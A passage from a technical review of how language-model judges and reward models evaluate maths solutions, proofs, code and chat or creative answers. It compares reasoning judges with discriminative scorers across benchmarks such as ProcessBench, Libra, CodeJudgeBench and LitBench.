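| Khalifa and colleagues, AIME 2024 | Best of 8 | 30* | 33* |
| *Reward Reasoning Model*, 7B | Pairwise accuracy, RewardBench Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 |
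| *Reward Reasoning Model*, 32B | Pairwise accuracy, RewardBench Reasoning | 90.9 | 98.3 |

Figures are percentages, and Liu and colleagues read the ones marked with an asterisk from charts. The two ThinkPRM results come from small sets of problems. AIME, an American competition for strong school students, had 30 problems in 2024, so a difference of three points is a single problem. Khalifa and colleagues used 100 problems from MATH-500, so the other difference is about seven problems.

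ThinkPRM and DiscPRM were also trained very differently. DiscPRM learned from about 712,000 step labels. ThinkPRM learned from 1,000 written checks covering about 8,000 labels, but it had a stronger teacher, because QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger reasoning model, wrote those checks. DiscPRM's base model had been trained to reason at length, and replacing its text output with a scoring layer may waste much of that training. The comparison is good evidence that ThinkPRM's method needs few labels, but weaker evidence about how much reasoning contributes.

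The last two rows of the table come closest to isolating the effect of reasoning. *Reward Reasoning Model* trained a direct judge on the same data and base models as its reasoning judge, and both judged the same pairs. Reasoning added 10.5 points at 7 billion parameters and 7.4 at 32 billion, on a category that includes code as well as maths. The 32B model without reasoning (90.9%) did about as well as the 7B model with it (90.0%).

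### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench tests whether a reward model can locate errors in 3,400 solutions. For each one, the model must identify the first paragraph with a mistake or report that there is none. The model's F1 score falls when it misses an error, puts it in the wrong place or reports one in a correct solution.

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) gave this task to general reasoning models that had not been trained as judges. In the simplest setup, the model read the whole solution and wrote one chain of thought. In another setup, it checked each step in a separate chain, with the earlier steps as context. Solutions had 7.56 steps on average, so checking every step took roughly as much compute as sampling eight chains on the whole solution and taking a majority vote. The table gives average F1 scores.

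| Model | One chain | Eight chains, majority vote | One chain per step | Several chains per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Checking steps one at a time beat voting with similar compute for all three models, but by less than one point for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Checking each step may work better because a judge reading a whole solution can skim a step that looks routine, and may skim the same step in all eight chains.

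Specialised scorers were still competitive. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a discriminative process reward model trained extensively on step labels, scored 73.5 without writing anything. If the last column used eight chains per step, the 7B reasoning model needed about 60 chains per solution to match that score. The reasoning models did better against the scorers on harder problems. QwQ-32B, checking each step once, scored 81.5 on GSM8K, while the 72B version of the scorer reached 87.3. On Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set, QwQ-32B led by 75.1 to 71.1. Most of ThinkPRM's lead over DiscPRM also came on the harder levels of MATH-500.

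Checking every step also makes a judge stricter. Suppose it wrongly flags a sound step 2% of the time and these mistakes are independent. In a correct ten-step solution, the chance that it flags at least one step is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The same study found that step-by-step checking rejected more correct solutions than judging the whole solution did, but the solutions it passed were more likely to be correct. Averaging the two scores gave better selections than either score alone.

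Choosing better among solutions can help more than generating more of them. Across seven test sets in maths, code and science, reasoning evaluators choosing among 8 solutions beat direct evaluators choosing among 64 by 4.3 to 6.6% at a similar compute budget.

Khalifa and colleagues found that reasoning models prompted to check steps, without being trained to do so, often gave no usable verdict. Some solved the problem from scratch and never returned to the solution they were supposed to check. Others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, accurate checks were mostly under 3,000 tokens long, while inaccurate ones clustered between 7,000 and 8,000. Changing a few words of the instruction could move the F1 score by 3 or 4 points. Training on the 1,000 written checks fixed most of these problems, so the untrained judges scored low partly because they failed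 to finish the task.

The quality of those training examples also matters. Khalifa and colleagues kept only checks whose verdict on every step matched a human label. They also tried keeping every check with the right overall verdict, which yielded 128,000 examples instead of 65,000, but the resulting judge was clearly worse. This looser filter can train the judge on bad checks, because a check can miss the actual error, mark a sound step as wrong and still correctly reject the solution.

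### When the judge cannot solve the problem

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Libra*, built a test from 3,740 solutions to hard problems from MATH-500 and AIME 2024 and 2025. Five reasoning models wrote the solutions, half of which are correct. The judge evaluates one solution at a time, without a reference answer or the solver's private reasoning.

Discriminative scorers had accuracies of 55.1% to 66.6%, even though Zhou and colleagues chose the cut-off for each scorer that maximised its accuracy on the test. General models without thinking ranged from 50.9% (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) to 69.1% (GPT-4.1). Models with thinking ranged from 73.7% to 78.8%, and a judge that Zhou and colleagues trained for the task reached 81.7%. The groups contain different models, so reasoning alone does not explain the gaps between them.

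The errors are more informative than the averages. This table converts the published counts into percentages.

| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no thinking | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 77.4 | 57.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, thinking | 90.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 88.3 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, thinking | 90.5 | 67.3 |
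| Libra-RM-32B-MATH, trained judge | 88.9 | 74.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 was nearly 10 points more accurate than GPT-4.1 overall because it recognised more of the correct solutions. It rejected slightly fewer of the wrong ones than GPT-4.1 did. It accepted about a third of the wrong solutions, which accounted for 78% of its errors.

If the judges in *Libra* had re-solved each problem independently, most of their errors would have been rejections of right solutions, because a judge that got its own, unrelated wrong answer would usually disagree with the solution. Most of their errors were instead acceptances of wrong solutions, so they must often have reached the same wrong answer as the solver or adopted the solution's answer after reading it. The first explanation is especially plausible here because DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B wrote three fifths of the solutions and also served as judges.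 The counts can't separate the two explanations, but a tester could do so by having the judge solve each problem before it sees the solution, and then checking whether its answer changes.

A published example of ThinkPRM's output shows how persuasion could work. The problem removes a small cube from the corner of a 4 × 2 × 2 block. The surface area stays at 40, as the solution states, because the cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones. ThinkPRM's output includes this reasoning, but at the end it raises the doubt that cuts can sometimes change the surface area, then dismisses it because the solution "seems to hold up". The verdict was correct here, but dismissing a justified doubt for the same reason would lead ThinkPRM to accept a wrong solution.

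Stephan, Zhu and colleagues found in *From Calculation to Adjudication* that difficult maths samples are harder to judge than easy ones. *S2J* (2025) describes solving ability as a bottleneck for judging, because models that solve problems equally well also judge about equally well. It also reports that models often misjudge solutions to problems they can solve, and calls this the solve-to-judge gap.

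Liu and colleagues tested ten models on solving maths problems and on judging solutions. This selection of the results shows each model's average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 and its average accuracy at judging solutions from three maths sets.

| Model | Solving AIME | Judging maths |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 90.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 71.1 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 24.9 | 69.4 |
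| GPT-4o | 12.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.9 | 60.0 |

Across all ten models, the correlation between these two columns is about 0.74, so they are related, but only loosely. The obvious exception is GPT-4o, which solved few AIME problems but judged better than every model except o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Liu and colleagues suspect that its training included judging tasks.

The two Qwen3-8B rows are more surprising, because thinking almost tripled the model's score on AIME but raised its judging accuracy by only 1.6 points. This may be partly because the judging problems were mostly easier than AIME, so the model could already solve many of them with a short explanation. The format may also matter. About half of Qwen3-4B's gain on RewardBench's Reasoning pairs came from no longer being influenced by the order of the answers, and a judge that sees one solution at a time cannot improve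 in this way. Someone who needs verdicts on single solutions should therefore not expect the large gains measured on pairs.

There is also a little evidence that teaching a model to solve problems makes it a better judge. When Zhou and colleagues added ordinary maths problems to their judge's training data, accuracy on their test rose from 76.2% to 77.1%. The effect is small, but the experiment changed the training data directly instead of comparing unrelated models.

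### Grading a proof

A judge of final answers has only one value to compare, and any valid method of finding that value works. When Laddha and colleagues put the reference answer in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged 97.5% of GSM8K solutions.

Proofs are different because the problem usually states the conclusion. For example, the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for a proof that, for any positive integers k and d, there is a number N such that for every odd n above N, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. The reference solution uses N = 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1), but a judge can't assess a proof by comparing its N with this one, because any larger N also works. The judge has to decide whether each step follows from the previous ones, including steps that aren't in the reference. Solving the problem helps the judge find the difficult part, but it still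 has to check whether the proof handles that part correctly.

Competition graders also give partial credit, usually on a scale from 0 to 7. How many points a missing case should lose depends on the graders' marking scheme, which cannot be worked out through mathematical reasoning. Grading a proof therefore involves both checking its correctness and applying something like a policy for awarding points.

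*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a 2026 study, tested five models on two sets of human-graded competition solutions, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. Letting the judge reason freely often made its grades less consistent and did not significantly change its performance. Having it reason in a prescribed structure restored agreement with human graders and often raised it above that of a judge scoring without reasoning. The effect was strongest for models built to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

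Judging a proof, unlike checking an answer, requires deciding which gaps matter and how much to deduct for them. A judge that reasons freely can make these decisions differently each time, while a fixed structure keeps them consistent. Methods that call a model several times, for example to stage a debate, did worse than simpler ones. The most reliable method used a single prompt to have the judge compare the solution with a reference. It ranked in the top three for all five models and first for three of them.

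*Mixture of Graders* ran 13 grading methods on the same two sets and also found that comparison with a reference was the best single default. However, a different method was best for the given problem in 76% of cases. This figure overstates the benefit of choosing a method for each problem, because one of 13 noisy methods will often beat the default by luck. Better evidence is that a small model, trained to choose a method from only the problem and its reference solution, reduced the squared grading error by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed method.

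A reference does not bring models up to the level of experts. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and planted errors in them, which produced 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gave i points and the other gave j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. A disagreement of four points counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one. Perfect agreement gives a value of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. The table shows results from a majority vote over 16 attempts, with the reference solution and marking scheme in the prompt.

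| Grader | Kappa | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | 0.76 | ±0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 |

Because the models ran in thinking mode, the test does not measure what reasoning adds. It does show that long reasoning alone is not enough for accurate judging. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the best kappa fell to 0.53. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without these aids, apparently because they could not follow the reference solution. The ranking of the models is uncertain because the test used only 48 proofs from six problems. The planted errors are also hard to spot because everything around them comes from a correct proof.

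Three of the four models in the table gave too many points, and other studies report the same tendency. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) sorted 64 disagreements between a judge and human graders. In 26 of them, the main difference was over how severely to penalize an error, often because the judge gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't in the solution. In 20, the judge was too lenient about logical gaps. *RefGrader* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably flagged incorrect solutions but struggled to set partial credit.

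*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 as a jury. It took the lowest score when their scores were within one point of each other, because the judges tended to be generous. Small flaws in the wording of the marking schemes often misled the judges and caused much of their disagreement with human graders. A clearer marking scheme may therefore help more than longer reasoning.

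At least one 2026 result is encouraging. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) compared automatic grades on 30 difficult olympiad-style problems with grades from experts who did not know the automatic ones, and found high consistency. The experts graded one full run each from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

Grading proofs as pass or fail avoids most of the trouble with partial credit, but the accuracy figures are easy to misread when most proofs fail. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* counts a score of at least 6 out of 7 as a pass, and only about 30% of its proofs passed. A judge that failed every proof would agree with the human graders 71.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B barely beat that at its lowest reasoning effort, with 72% accuracy. At its highest effort it reached 84%, making a little over half as many errors as a judge that failed every proof.

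## Judging code

A program can be right or wrong, like a maths solution, but it has no single final answer to compare because it must give the right output for every valid input. Where good tests exist, running them is better than asking a judge. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a difference between code-writing models stayed clear when the code was run, but at 128 attempts per problem it almost vanished under a judge that only read the code. However, much code has no tests or depends on software that is hard to set up, and then a judge has to predict what the program would do.

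### Running a program on paper

A judge reads the specification, picks an input and traces the code line by line, writing down the variables as they change. It then compares the predicted output with the one the specification requires. A single failing input shows that a program is wrong, so the judge's accuracy depends heavily on which inputs it picks.

Suppose that the task is to return the largest sum of any k neighbouring numbers in a list, and a model gives this answer:

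```python
def best_window(numbers, k):
    """Return the largest sum of k neighbouring numbers."""
    best = sum(numbers[:k])
    # Slide the window along the list
    for start in range(1, len(numbers) - k):
        best = max(best, sum(numbers[start:start + k]))
    return best
```

Python's `range` leaves out its upper limit, so the loop stops one step early and never reaches the last window. The limit should be `len(numbers) - k + 1`. For the list 4, 8, 1, 2 with k = 2, the program still returns 12, which is correct, because the best pair comes first. A judge that tried only this input would accept the program. A better choice is a list whose best pair comes last, such as 1, 2, 3, 9. A reasoning judge's trace might look like this:

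| Step | Window | Sum | Value of `best` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 1, 2 | 3 | 3 |
| start = 1 | 2, 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Loop ends, because `range(1, 2)` contains only 1 | – | – | 5 |

The program returns 5, but the right answer is 3 + 9 = 12.

A discriminative scorer can't write such a trace, and most of the program's features are good signs: clear variable names, a description at the top, a helpful comment and a standard method. The correct version differs only by "+ 1". A scorer trained on many similar programs might still detect that the usual "+ 1" is missing, but that training helps less with an unusual loop.

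Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested how much requiring an execution trace improves a model's judgments about code. Claude Opus 4.5 had to decide whether two patches (proposed changes to a codebase) would pass and fail the same tests. It could read the code but not run it. It either reasoned freely or filled in a template that required an execution trace for every test. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the model took about 2.8 times as many steps.

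One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Two patches are meant to print the last two digits of a year, and one of them uses a function called `format`. When the model reasoned freely, it assumed that this was Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. When it traced the call, it found a different `format`, defined in Django's own code, which expects a date and crashes when it gets a number.

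The template mostly prevented false alarms, so this example is not typical of the gain. The published percentages imply 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones, and the template added 15 correct verdicts on the equivalent pairs but only 3 on the others. Even with the template, the model missed 12 of the 70 real differences. The model reasoned in both conditions, so the experiment measures what tracing adds to free reasoning.

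### CodeJudgeBench

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, compared 26 judges on 5,352 pairs based on programming-contest problems. Strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers, and the contests' tests determined which were correct. There are three tasks:

- In code generation, the judge chooses between two programs.
- In code repair, it also gets a faulty program with its error message, and chooses between two fixes.
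- In unit-test generation, it sees no program at all. It chooses between two tests, each consisting of an input and a claimed output, and only one of the outputs is right.

Each generative judge saw every pair in both orders. This selection of the results gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Type | Generation | Repair | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thinking | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 |
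| Claude 4 Sonnet | Thinking | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| QwQ-32B | Thinking | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Thinking | 67.1 | 69.6 | 66.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Non-thinking | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Non-thinking | 58.9 | 61.3 | 51.5 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Discriminative scorer | 57.8 | 51.5 | 56.6 |

The unit-test results are the best evidence of how well judges simulate code, because a claimed output has almost no style to judge and the judge has to work out the right output itself. Generative judges without long thinking scored between 49% and 53%, which is close to guessing, while 14 of the 17 thinking models scored above 60%.

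However, the prompt had general "non-thinking" models write their own reference answer before judging, so the benchmark compares long, trained reasoning with a shorter kind. Because the models also differ in other ways, same-model tests are better evidence about reasoning itself. In one set of such tests, by Zhang and colleagues, coding was among the categories that gained most. The closest match in CodeJudgeBench is between Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which both descend from Qwen2.5. R1-Distill, the thinking model, led by 8 points on generation and 15 on unit tests, but the two had very different further training.

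Training a model to judge did not necessarily help. RM-R1-32B, which Chen and colleagues made by training R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as a judge, scored lower than the original model on all three tasks, with a gap of 8 points on unit tests. Jiang and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too little code.

Jiang and colleagues called a pair hard if few of the top judges got it right, so low scores on hard pairs partly result from that definition. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 36.6% on hard generation pairs, compared with 50.7% for AceCodeRM-7B, a small scorer. That does not mean that reasoning makes judges less accurate on hard programs, because the hard pairs are the ones on which reasoning judges failed.

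Which model wrote the code is a better guide to how hard it is to judge. Twelve judges averaged 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 62.1% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues suggest that coding style affects the verdicts. Another likely reason is that a stronger coding model fails mainly on harder problems, and its mistakes are harder to spot. If so, a judge will become less accurate as the models it judges improve, and an older test set will overstate its accuracy. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro was already nearly perfect on JudgeBench, whose coding pairs come from weaker models.

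### Comparing two programs or scoring one

CodeJudgeBench found that swapping the order of the two answers changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favoured the second answer on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate on programs when the right one came first, but more accurate on repairs when the right one came second, so a tester can't correct for its bias by assuming it always favours one position. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

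Averaging accuracy over both orders can hide a judge's sensitivity to order. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy on generation pairs (72.9% and 72.4%). Jiang and colleagues then sampled five programs per problem and required the judge to prefer a correct one to every incorrect one. On Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs, Qwen3-14B met this requirement 37.2% of the time and AceReason 29.9%, probably because AceReason is more sensitive to order.

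The effect can be larger when neither answer is clearly wrong. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) asked judges to predict which of two pieces of code a developer had preferred. Excluding pairs on which a judge changed its choice when their order was swapped raised its measured accuracy by 8 to 24 points for general models and 10 to 45 points for models trained as judges.

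Irrelevant text in the prompt can also change verdicts. In *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), a distracting cue lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%, although the tests stayed the same.

Scoring each program separately avoids order effects but causes ties. When Jiang and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 5, Qwen3-32B gave the correct program a higher score in 39.5% of pairs, a lower one in 11.4% and the same score in 49.2%. When the two scores differed, it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 74.9% when it saw both programs together. Those pairs were probably easier, but ties clearly caused most of the drop from 74.9% to 39.5%. A finer score, such as the probability of "Yes" that *Generative Verifiers* uses, should produce far fewer ties.

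### Scorers trained on code

In 2025, reasoning judges had a clear lead on RM-Bench's code pairs. Chen and colleagues reported 74.1% accuracy for RM-R1-32B, 63.7% for the best generative model in their non-reasoning group and 59.4% for the best discriminative scorer. By February 2026, scorers had caught up. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported 76.9% for a scorer with 8 billion parameters. The scorer at least matched RM-R1-32B, which is four times its size, but its 2.8-point lead is too small to mean much with 228 code prompts.

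CodeScaler's training data may explain much of this progress. Zhu and colleagues collected programs that a model had written during training on 24,000 contest problems with reliable tests. They used programs that passed every test as chosen answers and those that failed any test as rejected answers. They also used solutions to other problems as rejected answers, which penalises a scorer for rewarding good-looking code that does not fit the task. CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem to choose among eight programs, compared with 3.20 seconds for a method that wrote and ran its own tests.

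A reward model that does well on RM-Bench may not do well on subtler bugs. AceCodeRM-32B scored 72.1% on RM-Bench in Zhu and colleagues' tests but only 57.8% on code generation in CodeJudgeBench.

The strongest evidence for scorers comes from *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), which tested about 50 reward models on roughly 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. The models scored one program at a time, without a reference solution. Here are four of the results, in per cent.

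| Model | Type | Correctness | Speed | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-8B | Discriminative scorer | 91.8 | 83.7 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| CodeScaler-8B | Discriminative scorer | 87.4 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM | Generative | 79.3 | 66.8 | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| R3-Qwen3-8B | Reasoning judge | 52.9 | 39.9 | 27.2 | 29.4 |

Most of R3's accuracy scores are too far below chance for bad judgment alone to explain them. Paul and colleagues blame the coarseness of scores written as text. Coarse scores produce ties, and counting ties as errors would push accuracy below chance. Themis-RM also had an advantage because many of the test pairs, like its training data, come from changes that developers made to public code, although from different projects. These results are a good reason to use a trained scorer when each program needs its own score, but they are much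 weaker evidence about a reasoning judge that compares two programs side by side.

Paul and colleagues also found that asking about one quality at a time helps. Themis-RM-8B averaged 89.8% when the prompt named the relevant quality and 88.2% when it listed all five that the benchmark covers. A version trained without such prompts reached 87.9%.

Models that score partial programs are less developed than those that score partial maths solutions. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) reports that a search in September 2026 found no openly available model for scoring code step by step that met the paper's requirements for licensing and task fit.

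### Where reasoning stops helping

Long programs are hard to simulate because every step depends on the ones before it. If a judge gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a 20-step trace has an 82% chance of being correct, but a 200-step trace has only a 13% chance. Some models are much less reliable than that. In *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), GPT-4o was right about intermediate states 72.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B 64.8%. A judge can keep its traces short by choosing small inputs, but some bugs appear only with large ones.

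Reasoning also can't recover information the judge doesn't have, such as the contents of a database or the source code of an outside library. Ugare and Chandra found that in some of its remaining errors, Opus 4.5 had used a library function's name to guess what it did. In others, it noticed a real difference between two patches but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests.

Another common error among models is rejecting correct code as failing its specification, according to *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025). In the maths test *Libra*, by contrast, judges erred mostly by accepting wrong solutions. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that asking for an explanation and a proposed fix makes models reject correct code more often. The request for a fix may suggest that something is broken. Asking for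 a specific input on which the program fails might work better, since the judge would have to support its objection by tracing the program on that input.

Reasoning doesn't reliably help when the choice is a matter of taste. Mittal and colleagues compared 13 judges with developers' choices between two code completions, chat answers or edits. Even the best judges were only 6 to 18 points above chance, and models built to reason had no consistent advantage. On edits, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the two options was swapped, GPT-4o agreed with developers 54.1% of the time, compared with 53.4% for GPT-5 and 52.0% for DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. On a sample of 30 edits, the majority view of other human annotators matched the developer's choice only 66.7% of the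 time.

Themis-RM-8B's 86.1% on readability doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the labels come mostly from style improvements that projects had accepted. Those labels reflect conventions that many programmers share, and a scorer can learn them from examples. A developer choosing between two completions may also care about the rest of the file, the team's habits or how much explanation they want that day. So a team that wants a judge to enforce its own style will probably gain more from giving it examples of accepted code than from letting it reason for longer.

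## Judging chat answers and creative writing

A judge comparing two good bedtime stories has to predict which one people will like better, because neither contains a mistake that would settle the question. People often disagree, which limits how accurate any judge can be. If a share p of readers prefers story A, a judge that always picks the more popular story agrees with a randomly chosen reader max(p, 1 − p) of the time. If readers split 60–40 on every pair, a judge's expected accuracy against single votes can't exceed 60%, however long it reasons.

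Reasoning can still reveal that a story omits a character the user asked for, or that a long plot contradicts itself. Such faults make the comparison partly a correctness task. When neither answer has a fault, there is much less for reasoning to reveal. Thinking raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by only one point on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, and the true gain may be zero.

### Why writing reasons might make a judge worse

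A judge can much more easily write that one answer gives more examples or has clearer headings than explain why a joke works. If the verdict depends on the text the judge has just written, qualities that are easy to describe may count for more with the judge than with readers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) raises this possibility, citing earlier work on decisions whose criteria are hard to put into words.

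In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) read 50 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users write to a prompt and vote on the results. The more popular stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many of the less popular ones felt dry or confusing. Grammatical errors, which are among the easiest faults to point out, generally did not distinguish the less popular stories.

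In the same study, judges were noticeably more accurate when their explanations discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations had almost no relation to accuracy. This suggests that much of what judges write about stories has little to do with why readers preferred one story over another, though the correlation doesn't show that the explanations caused any errors.

Judges that don't reason first also have biases. They may favour longer answers, and having to give a reason might weaken that preference. Reasoning did make Qwen3-4B less susceptible to padding, but only on pairs where one answer was objectively better.

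### From a spread of scores to a firm verdict

Reasoning might also hide a judge's preference by making it more certain of a single score. A language model that scores a story from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each score. Suppose it gives story A a 45% chance of a 6 and a 55% chance of a 7, and story B an 80% chance of a 7 and a 20% chance of an 8. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the average is 6.55 for A and 7.2 for B, which shows a preference for B. If the judge first writes that each story is "solid but conventional", it may put almost all the probability on 7 both times, so the averages would be nearly equal too.

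In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this by asking judges for a verdict either immediately or after a brief explanation. This table gives the average standard deviation of the verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human votes on the answers, with the possible verdicts rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Task | No explanation | Explanation first |
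|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Score one answer | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4o | Score two answers together | 0.064 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o | Pick the better answer | 0.114 | 0.012 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Score one answer | 0.093 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Score two answers together | 0.092 | 0.047 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pick the better answer | 0.331 | 0.186 |

The explanation narrowed the spread in every row, and did the same on RewardBench. However, the judges wrote only one explanation per verdict, and a second explanation might have led to a different score. If S is the score and v the explanation, the full variance has two parts:

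Var(S) = E[Var(S | v)] + Var(E[S | v])

The experiment measures only the spread in a judge's verdicts that remains once the explanation is fixed. Verdicts also vary between explanations, and a judge that samples many chains of thought and averages their verdicts captures some of that variation. The table therefore shows that a single chain of thought hides a judge's uncertainty, but not that reasoning removes it.

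Accuracy often fell in this experiment when the spread narrowed, although a judge can be more certain and still pick the same answer. When judges gave scores and Wang, Zhang and Choi used the average score, leaving out the explanation gave higher accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. On RewardBench's Chat pairs, Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one answer at a time, rose from 89.0% to 95.8% without the explanation, while GPT-4o fell from 97.1% to 94.3%.

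Leaving out the explanation helped on maths and code as well as on judgments of taste, so the 30 out of 40 is not evidence that reasoning harms taste in particular. It helped in all 8 comparisons on maths and code, 7 of the 8 on Chat and 6 of the 8 on MT-Bench. A more likely cause is that a brief explanation committed these judges, three of which had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, to a score without solving the problem. Long reasoning in newer models helped on maths and code. The task also mattered, because the three small judges generally did better with an explanation when they had to pick a winner directly.

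The accuracy figures for MT-Bench cover only the pairs where the human voters were unanimous. When people disagree, a useful judge's probabilities should also reflect how close the choice is. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A. A judge that gives A a 60% chance and a judge that gives it a 100% chance both pick the majority's favourite, but the squared error is 0 for the first and (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 for the second. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, its squared error was lowest when it gave no explanation.

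Ni and colleagues asked models directly what share of people would choose each label, and told them to consider why people might disagree. One of their datasets, HelpSteer2, contains several people's preferences between the same pairs of chatbot answers. On the most disputed pairs, the average error across five model sizes was 27 percentage points for ordinary chat models without a chain of thought, 20 for chat models with one, and 24 for the DeepSeek-R1 models, which were trained to reason on problems with checkable answers. These differences almost disappeared when the prompt included worked examples.

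A chain of thought can therefore make a model take more account of disagreement if the prompt asks about it. The kind of training also seems to matter. Across all five datasets, which also covered hate speech and emotions, the R1 models beat ordinary chat models built on the same base in only 18% of comparisons on highly disputed items. Ni and colleagues found that, in a sample of hate speech and emotion cases, the R1 model usually treated the written guidelines as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the ordinary model took people's different backgrounds into account.

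### Perceiving qualities and weighing them

A judge has to notice how two answers differ and then decide how much each difference matters. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two steps, using 21 language models to judge 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 sources. Each model picked the better answer overall and, in separate prompts, the answer with more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail or humour.

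The judges mostly identified the same qualities. When two judges picked the same winner, they agreed on 91.9% of the qualities, and when they picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9%. These figures exclude two judges whose choices depended heavily on the order of the answers, and any comparison in which a judge picked a different winner when the order changed. With all 21 judges, the 85.9% figure drops to 83.6%.

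In one example, two answers suggest a home workout, and the remaining 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better. Yet all 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found answer A more insightful. Seven human raters were similar on 21 selected cases, agreeing on 57.6% of overall verdicts and 92.8% of the qualities.

To estimate how much each quality mattered to a judge, Cao and colleagues fitted this model to its overall verdicts:

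P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here dₖ records which answer has more of quality k, wₖ is the weight of that quality, b is a constant, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The workout case, with invented numbers, shows how the weights can decide the verdict. Insight counts as +1 because A has more of it, specificity counts as −1 because B has more, and everything else is left out. A judge with weights of 0.9 for insight and 0.5 for specificity has a σ(0.4) = 60% chance of preferring A. If writing out reasons doubled the weight of specificity, because specific details are easy to quote, that chance would fall to σ(−0.1) = 48%. The judge would then be slightly more likely to prefer B, even though it had noticed the same differences.

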